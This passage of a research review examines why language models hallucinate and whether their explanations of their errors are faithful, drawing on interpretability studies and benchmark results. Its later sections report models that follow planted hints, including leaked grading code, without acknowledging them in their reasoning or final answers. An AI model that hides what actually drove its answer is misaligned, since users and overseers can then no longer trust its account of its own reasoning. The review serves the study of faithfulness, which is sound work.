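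These models seem to be responding more to wording than to a judgement of their own confidence. If one explained an error with "I was overconfident", a reader would think it had compared its confidence with some standard and misjudged. Larger models do better. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four would have scored higher by never answering.

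### When one association outweighs another

Models make up birthdays because those facts are rare and guessing is rewarded. This doesn't explain the Suez error from the start of this report, because the canal's opening date is widely published. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) addresses errors of that kind, in which a model has the relevant facts but still gives the wrong answer.

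Their theory treats a question as a contest between two associations from pretraining. One leads to the right answer, and the other is a shortcut to a wrong one. One of their examples is a user who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, since short distances go with walking in most texts, though the car has to get there too. Under the theory's assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer against the right one are at least roughly

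(frequency of the shortcut ÷ frequency of the right association) × (strength of the shortcut's link to its answer ÷ strength of the right association's link to its answer)

If the shortcut occurred ten times as often in pretraining and both links were equally strong, the wrong answer would be about ten times as probable as the right one.

The main assumption, that nothing in the question changes the relative weight of the two associations, is severe because it amounts to assuming that the model ignores the decisive clue. Hu and colleagues also prove a version that lets the question strengthen or weaken each association by at most a factor of B. The model then still follows the shortcut if the shortcut is more than B² times as frequent as the other association, which means more than nine times for B = 3. Applying either version to an actual error requires knowing how frequent each association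 is.

The researchers built a benchmark called TrapQA to test the idea. Its larger part has 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit both, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. For example, one question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and belonged to the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and offers Albert Einstein and Edward Witten as the possible answers. In separate conversations, the researchers also asked the model whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. No model could search the web.

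| Model and setting | Errors | Both facts right when asked separately | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 699 (23.9%) | 424 | 266 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 182 (6.2%) | 66 | 107 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 1,089 (37.2%) | 600 | 468 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 309 (10.6%) | 140 | 152 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 73 (2.5%) | 57 | 16 | 0 |
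| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 92 (3.1%) | 74 | 18 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 344 (11.8%) | 198 | 134 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 300 (10.3%) | 159 | 133 | 8 |

Gemini's error rates may be low partly because it helped write the questions. In every setting, though, 36% to 80% of the errors came from questions where the model got both facts right when asked about them separately. "I did not know" would be a false explanation of such an error, or at best a very incomplete one.

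The share is somewhat inflated because a model can get a yes-or-no question right by luck. A model that knows one of the facts and guesses the other at random will get both right as often as it gets only one right. So in the worst case, luck could produce about as many "both right" errors as there are "one right" errors. That could account for all the "both right" errors for Claude with high thinking and for DeepSeek's reasoning model. The finding holds in the other six settings, with about 158 errors left over for Claude with low thinking but only 26 for GPT-5.2 with high thinking.

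Knowing the facts still matters a great deal. GPT-5.2 with high thinking erred on 6% of the questions for which it had both facts right and on 37% of the rest. When the researchers put both scientists' full profiles into the question, six of the eight settings made no errors. As with the Suez date, this result alone does not show that the models had lacked the facts.

In a smaller set of 500 everyday questions, each question contains the decisive fact, so the model doesn't need to have stored it. In one, a mechanic is waiting to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. DeepSeek's chat model chose the wrong action on 36.4% of these questions, Claude on 16.2%, GPT on 8.8% and Gemini on 3.6%. These mistakes are not quite factual errors, but the explanation "I had no access to the information" would clearly be false for them.

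The evidence that frequency is the cause is much weaker. Hu and colleagues measured each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia page. In all eight settings, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas they should be more common if models simply produced the names that appeared more often in their training data. For GPT-5.2 with high thinking, the error rate was 8.2% when the wrong scientist was more famous and 13.5% otherwise.

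Hu and colleagues reply that the shortcut is a particular association, such as that between a scientist and a prize, rather than the name itself. That may be right, and fame may also help a model by giving it more information about what a person did not win. But they did not count how often any of these associations occur in pretraining text, and they say they have not identified frequency imbalance as the unique cause of each error. Without those counts, one can attribute almost any wrong answer to a shortcut after the fact.

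### From a rate to a single error

These accounts explain why errors of some kind occur at some rate, but they settle little about a single answer such as the Suez error. The once-only result does not apply, because the date is so common. The scoring argument may explain why the assistant gave a date instead of abstaining, but it fails the contrastive test because it applies to correct answers too. 1869 almost certainly appears beside the canal's name more often than 1859 does, so the frequency account, which at first seems the most promising, would also need something in the question's wording to have favoured the start of construction. Only an experiment on this question, or a trace of the network's activity, could show that.

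General knowledge about why models make errors can sometimes correctly explain a particular error. If a model invents the birthday of someone mentioned only once, in an obituary, "I had no reliable information about this person" is very probably the right explanation, because missing information causes most errors about such facts. The same inference would be little better than a coin toss for the scientist questions. When GPT-5.2 with high thinking answered these questions incorrectly, it had both facts right in 53% of cases and missed at least one in the rest.

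A model can also repeat a theory of why errors happen without applying it to a particular error. Published text contains many general explanations of hallucination. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* attributes it to errors in the training data and to models' inability to verify their output. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, explains that a model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) lists three general explanations: training and scoring that favour guesses, a mathematical proof that no model can be right about everything, and human feedback that rewards agreement. A model that has learned from such text could give any of these explanations for any error, and for a correct answer that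 a user wrongly disputes.

To test whether a model does more than recite, an experimenter could ask it to explain three errors with different likely causes: a wrong date for an obscure birthday, a miscounted letter, and a wrong answer to a question that combines facts about two scientists, each of which the model reliably gets right on its own. The experimenter would also ask it to explain a correct answer that the user calls wrong. If the model gives "my training data was incomplete" as the reason all four times, it is using a stock phrase, even though the phrase is probably true of the birthday. If the reasons vary in the right way, the model has at least matched its explanation to the type of question, but a well-read observer could do that too.

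## What happens inside a model that gives a false answer

To find the cause of a single false answer, researchers have to examine the activations that produced it and then change them. Most who have done this studied why a model answered instead of abstaining, while others studied why it failed to produce the right answer.

Each layer of a network contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activations at each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, and after the last layer the network converts that total into a score for each possible next token. Researchers search the activations for features. A feature is a direction in the activations, or a pattern across many numbers, that represents a recognisable concept such as a city or an apology. Adding more of the pattern strengthens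 the feature. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together produce a behaviour.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a name. They used two versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of small open models, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the rest.

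They then compared the activations at the last token of each name, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, and the best of them did so for players, films, cities and songs. In the smaller model, one feature was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". Another was active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men", an invented film.

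To test whether these features affect answers, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names while adding one of the features to its activations. The unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time. It also made the model decline to answer a question about a famous player. When the researchers added the known-name feature instead, the model declined slightly less often than usual, and in one example it made up facts about Wilson Brown. The larger Gemma model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

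The added features were about twice as large as the model's own activations at that point. Adding that much of a feature shows what it can do, but not that its normal level determined any particular answer. In a more convincing experiment, the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write to the unknown-name direction, and the model then abstained much less often. The original model's abstentions must therefore have depended largely on that direction.

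The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. Certain attention heads in the later layers fetch facts from the last token of a name. When the researchers added the unknown-name feature at that token, these heads gave the name less weight, even if the model had learned facts about it. If the feature became active on such a name by mistake, the model could fail to retrieve those facts.

The features also have a small effect on the model's reports about its own knowledge. The researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about whether it was sure it knew each name, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Adding the known-name feature strengthened this lean, and adding the unknown-name feature to a known name weakened it. This is some evidence that a self-report can draw on the same signal that affects whether the model answers. In normal use, though, the signal was too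 weak to stop the model from answering "yes" for unknown names.

### Default abstention in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features lead Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, to answer or abstain. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that computes with 30 million features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. For any prompt, they could then graph which features raised or lowered which others on the way to the output. Because the graph describes the substitute, they checked it by strengthening or weakening the same features in the original model.

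The researchers tested the model with the name Michael Batkin, which it had no information about. When the model had to continue the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it named pickleball. When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it replied that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Features related to sport still pushed the assistant towards naming one, but a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" outweighed them.

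Features for unfamiliar names activated the "can't answer" group, and so did features that are active whenever the text has the form of a conversation between a user and an assistant. The researchers concluded that the "can't answer" features are on by default, so the assistant will abstain unless something suppresses them.

When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group of features, and the model answered "Basketball".

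The researchers then asked the model about academic papers. When asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model abstained, and none of the "known answer" features were active. When asked to name one by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. This time several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were active, though more weakly. The researchers suggested that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model did not know the answer.

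They changed the strength of the "known answer" features in all four cases:

| Question | Normal output | Change to "known answer" features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Abstains | Strengthen | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | "Basketball" | Weaken | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
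| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Abstains | Strengthen | Invents an answer |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper by other people | Weaken substantially | Eventually abstains |

All four results fit the proposed circuit, but the changes to the features had to be large compared with their normal activity. In one test, strengthening the "unknown name" features failed to make the model abstain on the Jordan question. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also wrote that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are the successes. The Karpathy answer is their only traced example of a natural hallucination about a person.

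Activity in an "I don't know" feature also does not always mean that the model lacks the answer. In an example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, a Haiku model played a preschool child. The role made such a feature more active, although the model could answer the question when it was not playing a part.

### Models that answer by default

Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are old models, and later work suggests that not every model abstains by default. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested small open models on 784 factual questions. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147. All of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended. It never abstained on obscure questions about earlier events, though it got two thirds of them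 wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards (Rod Steiger won).

Kazei then searched a dictionary of 32,768 features for any that distinguished abstentions from wrong answers. One feature produced the opening words of an abstention, which in this model are nearly always some version of "As of my knowledge cutoff". No comparable feature marked the wrong answers, and the strongest candidates reflected the topic or phrasing of the question. Kazei concluded that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and abstains only when something triggers it, which is the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. On this view, the usual process produces a wrong answer when the model lacks the fact.

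The conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The dictionary captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so the search could have missed a feature for wrong answers. The 1968 question also names the Academy Awards, a very familiar subject that might have suppressed abstention in Claude too. Asking both models about unfamiliar names would be a fairer comparison. Kazei groups Llama 3.2 3B with Claude because Llama abstained on 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly, but this behaviour does not show which features suppress which.

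Kazei also pushed Qwen's activations towards abstention on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly. With a push nearly as large as the activations, 97% of the replies opened with words typical of an abstention, but only 30% went on to abstain. The rest opened with a phrase like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Forcing the model to begin with those words, without changing its activations, also produced abstentions about a third of the time, so the push seems to work by determining the first word of the reply.

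Pushing in the opposite direction turned most abstentions into wrong answers, so the model had not been abstaining on questions it could answer correctly. Of the answers that were already correct, 93% stayed correct. If Qwen3-1.7B wrote "I should have said I didn't know", the sentence would describe an opening it could have produced, but it may be that neither answering nor abstaining depended on an assessment of its knowledge.

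### The commit-abstain circuit

Lindsey and colleagues describe competing features, some that promote answering and others that suppress it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures this competition just before the first token of a reply in ten open models. The models have 3 to 14 billion weights and come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

At that point, the network has computed a score, called a logit, for every possible token. The researchers collected the tokens that begin phrases such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin compares the best token of each kind:

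Δ = logit of the top answering token − logit of the top abstaining token

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. Δ is a difference between logits, so e^Δ is a ratio of probabilities. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a Δ of 3.25, so its top answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as its top abstaining token. Across all the models, the sign of Δ matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

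Since every component adds its output to the same running total, the margin can be split up:

Δ = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here v_k is the contribution of component k, and κ is a remainder that comes from no attention head or MLP. To calculate v_k, the researchers measured how far the component's output pointed towards the top answering token and away from the top abstaining one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the early layers contribute +6 and the late layers −4, and that κ is zero. The margin is then +2 and the model answers, although the late layers pushed the other way. (The split is exact only if a final rescaling step stays fixed, which the researchers assumed.)

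The models were tested on three sets of questions, each with answerable and unanswerable ones. In one set, the unanswerable questions have no definitive answer. In another, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer. Questions in the third set require several steps of reasoning, and the unanswerable ones lack one of the necessary documents.

A randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The activations therefore carry information about whether a question has an answer. But the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. That figure ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The models also leaned towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions, so calling them overconfident would be too simple.

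Nguyen and colleagues tracked the total of these contributions from layer to layer. Through the first 80% of the layers, the total rose in favour of answering, even on questions where the model ended up abstaining. It then fell sharply when the model correctly abstained, but when the model wrongly answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the network before it began to fall. The researchers describe this as a correction that comes late and is often too weak.

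To find the components responsible, the researchers multiplied the output of each attention head and MLP by an adjustable number between zero and one. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained these multipliers to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice from the same point, once pushing all the multipliers toward one and once pushing them toward zero. Most multipliers moved in the direction they were pushed. The researchers called a component "commitment-promoting" if its multiplier stayed high when pushed toward zero, and "abstention-promoting" if its multiplier stayed low when pushed toward one. These two groups form the circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of the components, depending on the model.

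The group names can be misleading. Training keeps a component's dial open when the component adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that pushed towards abstaining only when a question had no answer would also meet this condition, and would be counted as commitment-promoting. This may explain why removing the "commitment-promoting" components changed abstentions into answers far more often than answers into abstentions (31.7% against 3.4%), which the researchers found counterintuitive. Removing them also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, as one would expect if some of these components detect that a question has no answer.

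The "abstention-promoting" components seem less selective. When the researchers amplified them by up to three times, wrong answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrong abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening this late correction would mostly replace wrong answers with wrong abstentions.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit's individual contributions instead of their sum. It decided correctly whether to answer 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin alone. The network therefore contained useful information that it lost by adding the contributions together. For these errors, "I had no way to tell that the question was unanswerable" would often be a false explanation.

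None of this covers the Suez error. A question that has no answer differs from one whose answer the model has not learned, and both differ from one the model gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues say they did not study incorrect answers to answerable questions. A model may also recognise many unanswerable questions from their wording alone, for instance because they ask about the distant future, which would require no information about what the model knows.

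### Facts a model lacks and facts it fails to retrieve

When a question has an answer, a model can get it wrong because it stored too little about the subject or failed to retrieve what it had stored. "I didn't know" is a faithful explanation only in the first case. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tried to distinguish these two causes inside three older open models, Llama-2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, using about 80,000 incomplete sentences such as "The capital city of France is".

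Earlier research had found that models complete such sentences in two steps. MLPs in the lower layers first add facts about the subject to the activations at its last token. Attention heads in the upper layers then select the fact that completes the sentence. Yu and colleagues checked whether the right answer was available after the first step by converting the intermediate activations into token scores, as if they came from the last layer. They attributed the error to a lack of information about the subject if the right answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, and to a failure to extract the answer if it did.

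By this measure, extraction failures made up 78% of Llama-2's errors, 70% of Pythia's and 33% of GPT-J's. The exact percentages deserve little weight, partly because the threshold is generous. For Llama-2, the top 1% is 320 tokens, which could include "France" for almost any question about a European city. A missing answer is also ambiguous, since the model may have stored the fact in its weights but not retrieved it for this question.

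The evidence for two separate mechanisms is better. The researchers added random noise to the subject's name and kept the runs in which this moved the model towards the right answer. They then swapped individual activations between those runs and the original ones to see which affected the model's preference for the false answer. The lower MLPs mattered most for errors the researchers had attributed to missing information, while the attention heads in the upper layers, just before the answer, mattered most for extraction failures.

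The two groups of errors also differed in ways that do not depend on that threshold. Random noise made the model prefer the right answer in 55% of attempts for extraction failures, compared with 14% for the other errors. This would be expected if the model already nearly preferred the right answer in extraction failures. In both groups, the subject's name was more strongly linked to the false answer than to the true one, and the links were stronger overall in extraction failures. That fits the theory of Hu and colleagues, in which a familiar association outweighs the right one. Yu and colleagues also write that the models were less certain when they lacked information, but their figures show a slight difference in the opposite direction.

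Newer models have stored many more facts, so failures to retrieve account for a larger share of their errors. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without looking at activations. In one task, they gave each model the article's text up to the key word of a fact and asked it to continue. In another, they added a direct question to the end of the same text. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it without the article, two in the original direction and two in reverse.

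The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without a chain of thought they failed on 26% to 34% of all the facts by the stricter standard. For example, a model may complete a sentence about where Oasis played their first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. When allowed to reason, the models failed on 11% or 12%.

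Rare facts were especially hard to retrieve. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Changing the wording of a question made no significant difference, but reversing its direction often did. When choosing from a list of answers, most models still did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones.

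These results complicate the previous section's account of rare facts. A model that gives a wrong answer about an obscure subject may have the right one in its weights, at least if the subject has a Wikipedia page. The results don't contradict Kalai and colleagues' proof, which concerns facts that appear only once in the training data, such as a private person's birthday. The reported share of stored facts may be slightly too high, because the preceding text can help a model guess, though the researchers tried to choose facts it could not guess.

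Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Users can therefore roughly check a model's claim that it didn't know something. If the same model gets the answer right after reasoning for longer without any new source, it had probably stored the fact, and the explanation was wrong. For the Suez error, an experimenter could also give the model an encyclopedia article about the canal that stops just before giving the year the canal opened and doesn't mention that year anywhere else. If the model continued with 1869, it had stored the right date.

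### Which reason fits the Karpathy error

Suppose a user had told Claude 3.5 Haiku that Karpathy did not write the ImageNet paper and asked why it had said he did. Lindsey and colleagues' trace of how the model produced that answer would let us judge its explanation.

"I had no access to a list of publications" fails the contrastive test because the model had no such list for Batson either, but abstained in that case. "I didn't know any of Karpathy's papers" fails for the same reason and may also be false. Lindsey and colleagues write that the model didn't know the answer, but they do not report testing whether it had stored the title of a real Karpathy paper. An experimenter could ask the model who wrote "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", which Karpathy wrote with Fei-Fei Li. If the model named Karpathy, the original error would be partly a failure of recall.

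The explanation "I was pattern-matching" probably accounts for the model's choice of title. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, and the ImageNet paper is one of that field's most famous. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this association led to the title, but they did not weaken it to see whether the title would change. Pattern-matching also does not explain why the model gave a title for Karpathy at all but none for Batson.

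If the association did supply the title, there may have been little sign inside the model that the title was wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that come from a strong but false association with the subject from errors that are detached from the subject. Models produce the first kind through much the same internal process as correct recall. Detectors that looked for these errors in the activations of Llama models ranged from no better than chance to moderately good. Haiku is a different model, so these results only suggest what may have happened in the Karpathy case.

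The trace gives no evidence that the model misread the question or made a slip. It answered with the title of a research paper, as the question required. The researchers report no sign of a correct title at an earlier step, but their method captures only part of the computation and could have missed one.

Overconfidence is the remaining explanation, and it comes closest. The model answered when it should have abstained, and it abstained when the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough. But a good test of overconfidence would also leave correct answers unchanged, and weakening the same features sometimes disrupted the answer about Michael Jordan. The trace also shows only features that respond to a familiar name and suppress abstention, with no estimate of the chance that the title was right.

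"I recognised the name and so did not hold back" would be a more exact explanation than any of these. It identifies something that was different in the Batson question, where the model abstained. It also makes testable predictions, such as that the model will invent papers for other famous researchers whose work it cannot recall, and will abstain more often if the user describes the same people without naming them. It doesn't explain why the model chose this title, so a fuller account would add that the model named a famous paper from Karpathy's field. The first part has some support from interventions, though these were very strong and were made on a single prompt. The second part is a reasonable guess.

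The same explanation could be false if another model gave it. If Qwen3-1.7B does answer by default, it would invent papers for unfamiliar names too. The training data of newer models may well include discussion of the Karpathy example, so they could repeat this explanation for any false reference.

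## Tests in which the cause of the wrong answer is known

Lindsey and colleagues had to train a substitute network to trace the Karpathy error, and they still found only part of the mechanism. Other researchers avoid this problem by causing the error themselves. They add a sentence, called a planted cue, to a question to push the model towards a chosen answer, then check whether the model's stated reasons mention the cue.

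For the Suez question, a cue might be "A historian who checked this question concluded that the canal opened in 1859." Suppose a model answers 1859 in 90 of 100 runs with the cue and in 20 of 100 without it. The cue raised the rate of this wrong answer by 70 percentage points, so it caused about 70 of the 90 wrong answers. The model would probably have given the other 20 anyway, and an explanation of one of those could leave out the historian and still be faithful. Without the uncued runs, an experimenter could not tell how many explanations should mention the cue.

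Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they tested models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, with cues such as an answer credited to an authority figure. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their chains of thought.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Most later studies have also examined chains of thought. A chain of thought can influence the answer, whereas a self-explanation is written after the answer is fixed. A model could mention a cue in one and omit it from the other, so results for chains of thought don't carry over to self-explanations.

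In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. One hint was the user's own opinion, and another was grading code that gave away the expected answer. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so the models were not omitting it for brevity.

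Young then repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using more explicit hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged an answer key obtained through unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

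These rates are only approximate. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues reported 39%, Chua and Evans (2025) reported 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young reported 74.8%. The studies used different hints and different ways of deciding whether a chain of thought had acknowledged one. Young scored the same transcripts in two ways. For hints that cited an expert, a procedure that first searched for keywords found acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases, while Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, found it in 53.9%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) uses a looser keyword search, which counts phrases such as "note that" and "observe" as signs of acknowledgment, though they are common in reasoning unrelated to a hint.

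Comparisons within one study are safer. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the cue's influence 7% of the time, compared with 59% for R1. Models trained to reason therefore seem to disclose a cue's influence more often, at least in the chain of thought.

### Hints and newer models

In 2025, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for several Claude models that these tests had become uninformative because newer models rarely followed the hints. Redwood Research checked this in *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work* (2026) and found that all 30 models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost stopped deferring to the user's opinion. But after ten worked examples in which a black square marked the right option, placing the square next to a wrong option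 still led the model to choose it on 24% of the questions.

The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints more often than most and rarely acknowledged them. The low rate of acknowledgment is uncertain because OpenAI publishes only a summary of these models' reasoning, which may omit a hint that the full text mentions. Redwood Research also could not reproduce the figures that Chen and colleagues published for DeepSeek-R1. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rated R1's chains of thought as far more faithful. When the older Claude 3 Opus judged the same transcripts, the result was close to the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported, so the low early rates may partly reflect the choice of judge.

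All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. The gap shrank to 19 points after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. Young cites an earlier study in which R1, working on logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is mildly encouraging for someone using a model's reasoning to investigate an error. A wrong hint may be harder to leave out because the rest of the reasoning does not lead to the hinted answer.

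Whether a model discloses a cue's influence also depends on where the cue comes from. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models a question on a contested subject and information about the user's preferences, such as the user's politics. They placed the same text either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, as if the model had looked it up. When answers followed the preference, every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring the answer if the information came from a tool than if it came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B.

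In a separate task, each of the 11 models tested identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, so the unacknowledged use was not simply a failure to understand the cues. An instruction to name the source of all relevant information narrowed the gap in unacknowledged use between the two channels for seven models and widened it for four. The questions were matters of opinion, so the answers were not factual errors. But an assistant that searches the web gets many of its facts from tools. If the same pattern holds for facts, the assistant will be less likely to acknowledge in its reasoning a false date from a retrieved page than one that the user typed.

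Most users read only the final answer. When Young searched the chains of thought and final answers separately for keywords, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A milder reading is that models normally use the final answer to argue for an option, not to recount how they reached it. Either way, when the final answer omits the hint, most users won't learn about it unless the model mentions it when asked.

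### Explanations written after the answer

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports the most detailed test of explanations given after the answer, using 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The cue, placed before the question, was "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The models answered without a chain of thought. The prompt for the explanation then showed the question with X as the model's answer, followed by "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and the model completed the sentence in at most 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words.

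| Model | Rise in the wrong answer named by the cue | Explanations that named the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 percentage points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 percentage points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 percentage points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 percentage points | 1.37% |

Without the cue, the first three models chose the option it named about 22% of the time. The cue therefore caused roughly three quarters of the answers that agreed with it, and faithful explanations would have mentioned the expert about that often.

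The overall rate for Qwen3-8B overstates how faithful its explanations were. The prompt always presented X as the model's answer, even when the model had rejected X. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of those cases, often to disagree, but in only 3.1% of the cases where it had followed the cue. By these rates, more than half of its mentions of the expert came from explanations of an answer it had not given.

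The automatic detector missed too few mentions of the expert to explain the low rates. Eftekharizadeh read every explanation it had flagged, searched the rest with a much wider vocabulary, and found only eight missed mentions among 8,464 explanations. Seven of the eight broke off at the 48-token limit just before the word that would have identified the expert. Longer explanations might have mentioned the expert more often, and an opening "Because" invites an argument about the question itself. The rates therefore apply to short answers to this prompt, and a user who asked "Did anything in my message influence you?" might get a different reply.

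*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* distinguishes models that mention a hint unprompted from those that reveal it only when asked directly. An admission in response to a direct question is weaker evidence because the question has already suggested the cause. The experimenter would need to ask the same question about answers that the hint did not change and see whether the model also attributes those to the hint.

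### What an omission leaves open

An explanation that omits the main cause of an answer is at best incomplete, but the omission does not show whether that cause influenced the explanation. The model may have written the explanation from the question and the chosen option alone, or the expert's opinion may have affected which arguments it wrote or how firmly it wrote them. Either process could produce the same text, with no mention of the opinion.

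A better question or further training might get the model to name the cue if the cue already influences the explanation. Otherwise, training might only teach the model to guess that experts are influential.

Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for what the paper calls causal access. An explanation has causal access to the cue if replacing the internal representation of one cue with that of another changes the explanation to match the new cue. The change must also be larger than the change from a comparable edit that carries no information about which option the cue named, because almost any edit to a network's activations changes its output somewhat.

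Researchers commonly support claims like this one with three kinds of evidence. They find the components that produce an effect (attribution), copy activations from one pass into another (transport), or find a direction in the activations that represents the cause (recovery). Eftekharizadeh tried all three and designed a separate control for each.

### Finding components and copying activations

In attribution, an experimenter switches off or replaces attention heads and MLPs one at a time and measures how much the output changes each time. In an earlier test on Qwen3-1.7B with a different cue, 24 of the 476 components accounted for 91% of the cue's effect on the answer. That was 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kinds from the same layers, so the method can locate a strong effect.

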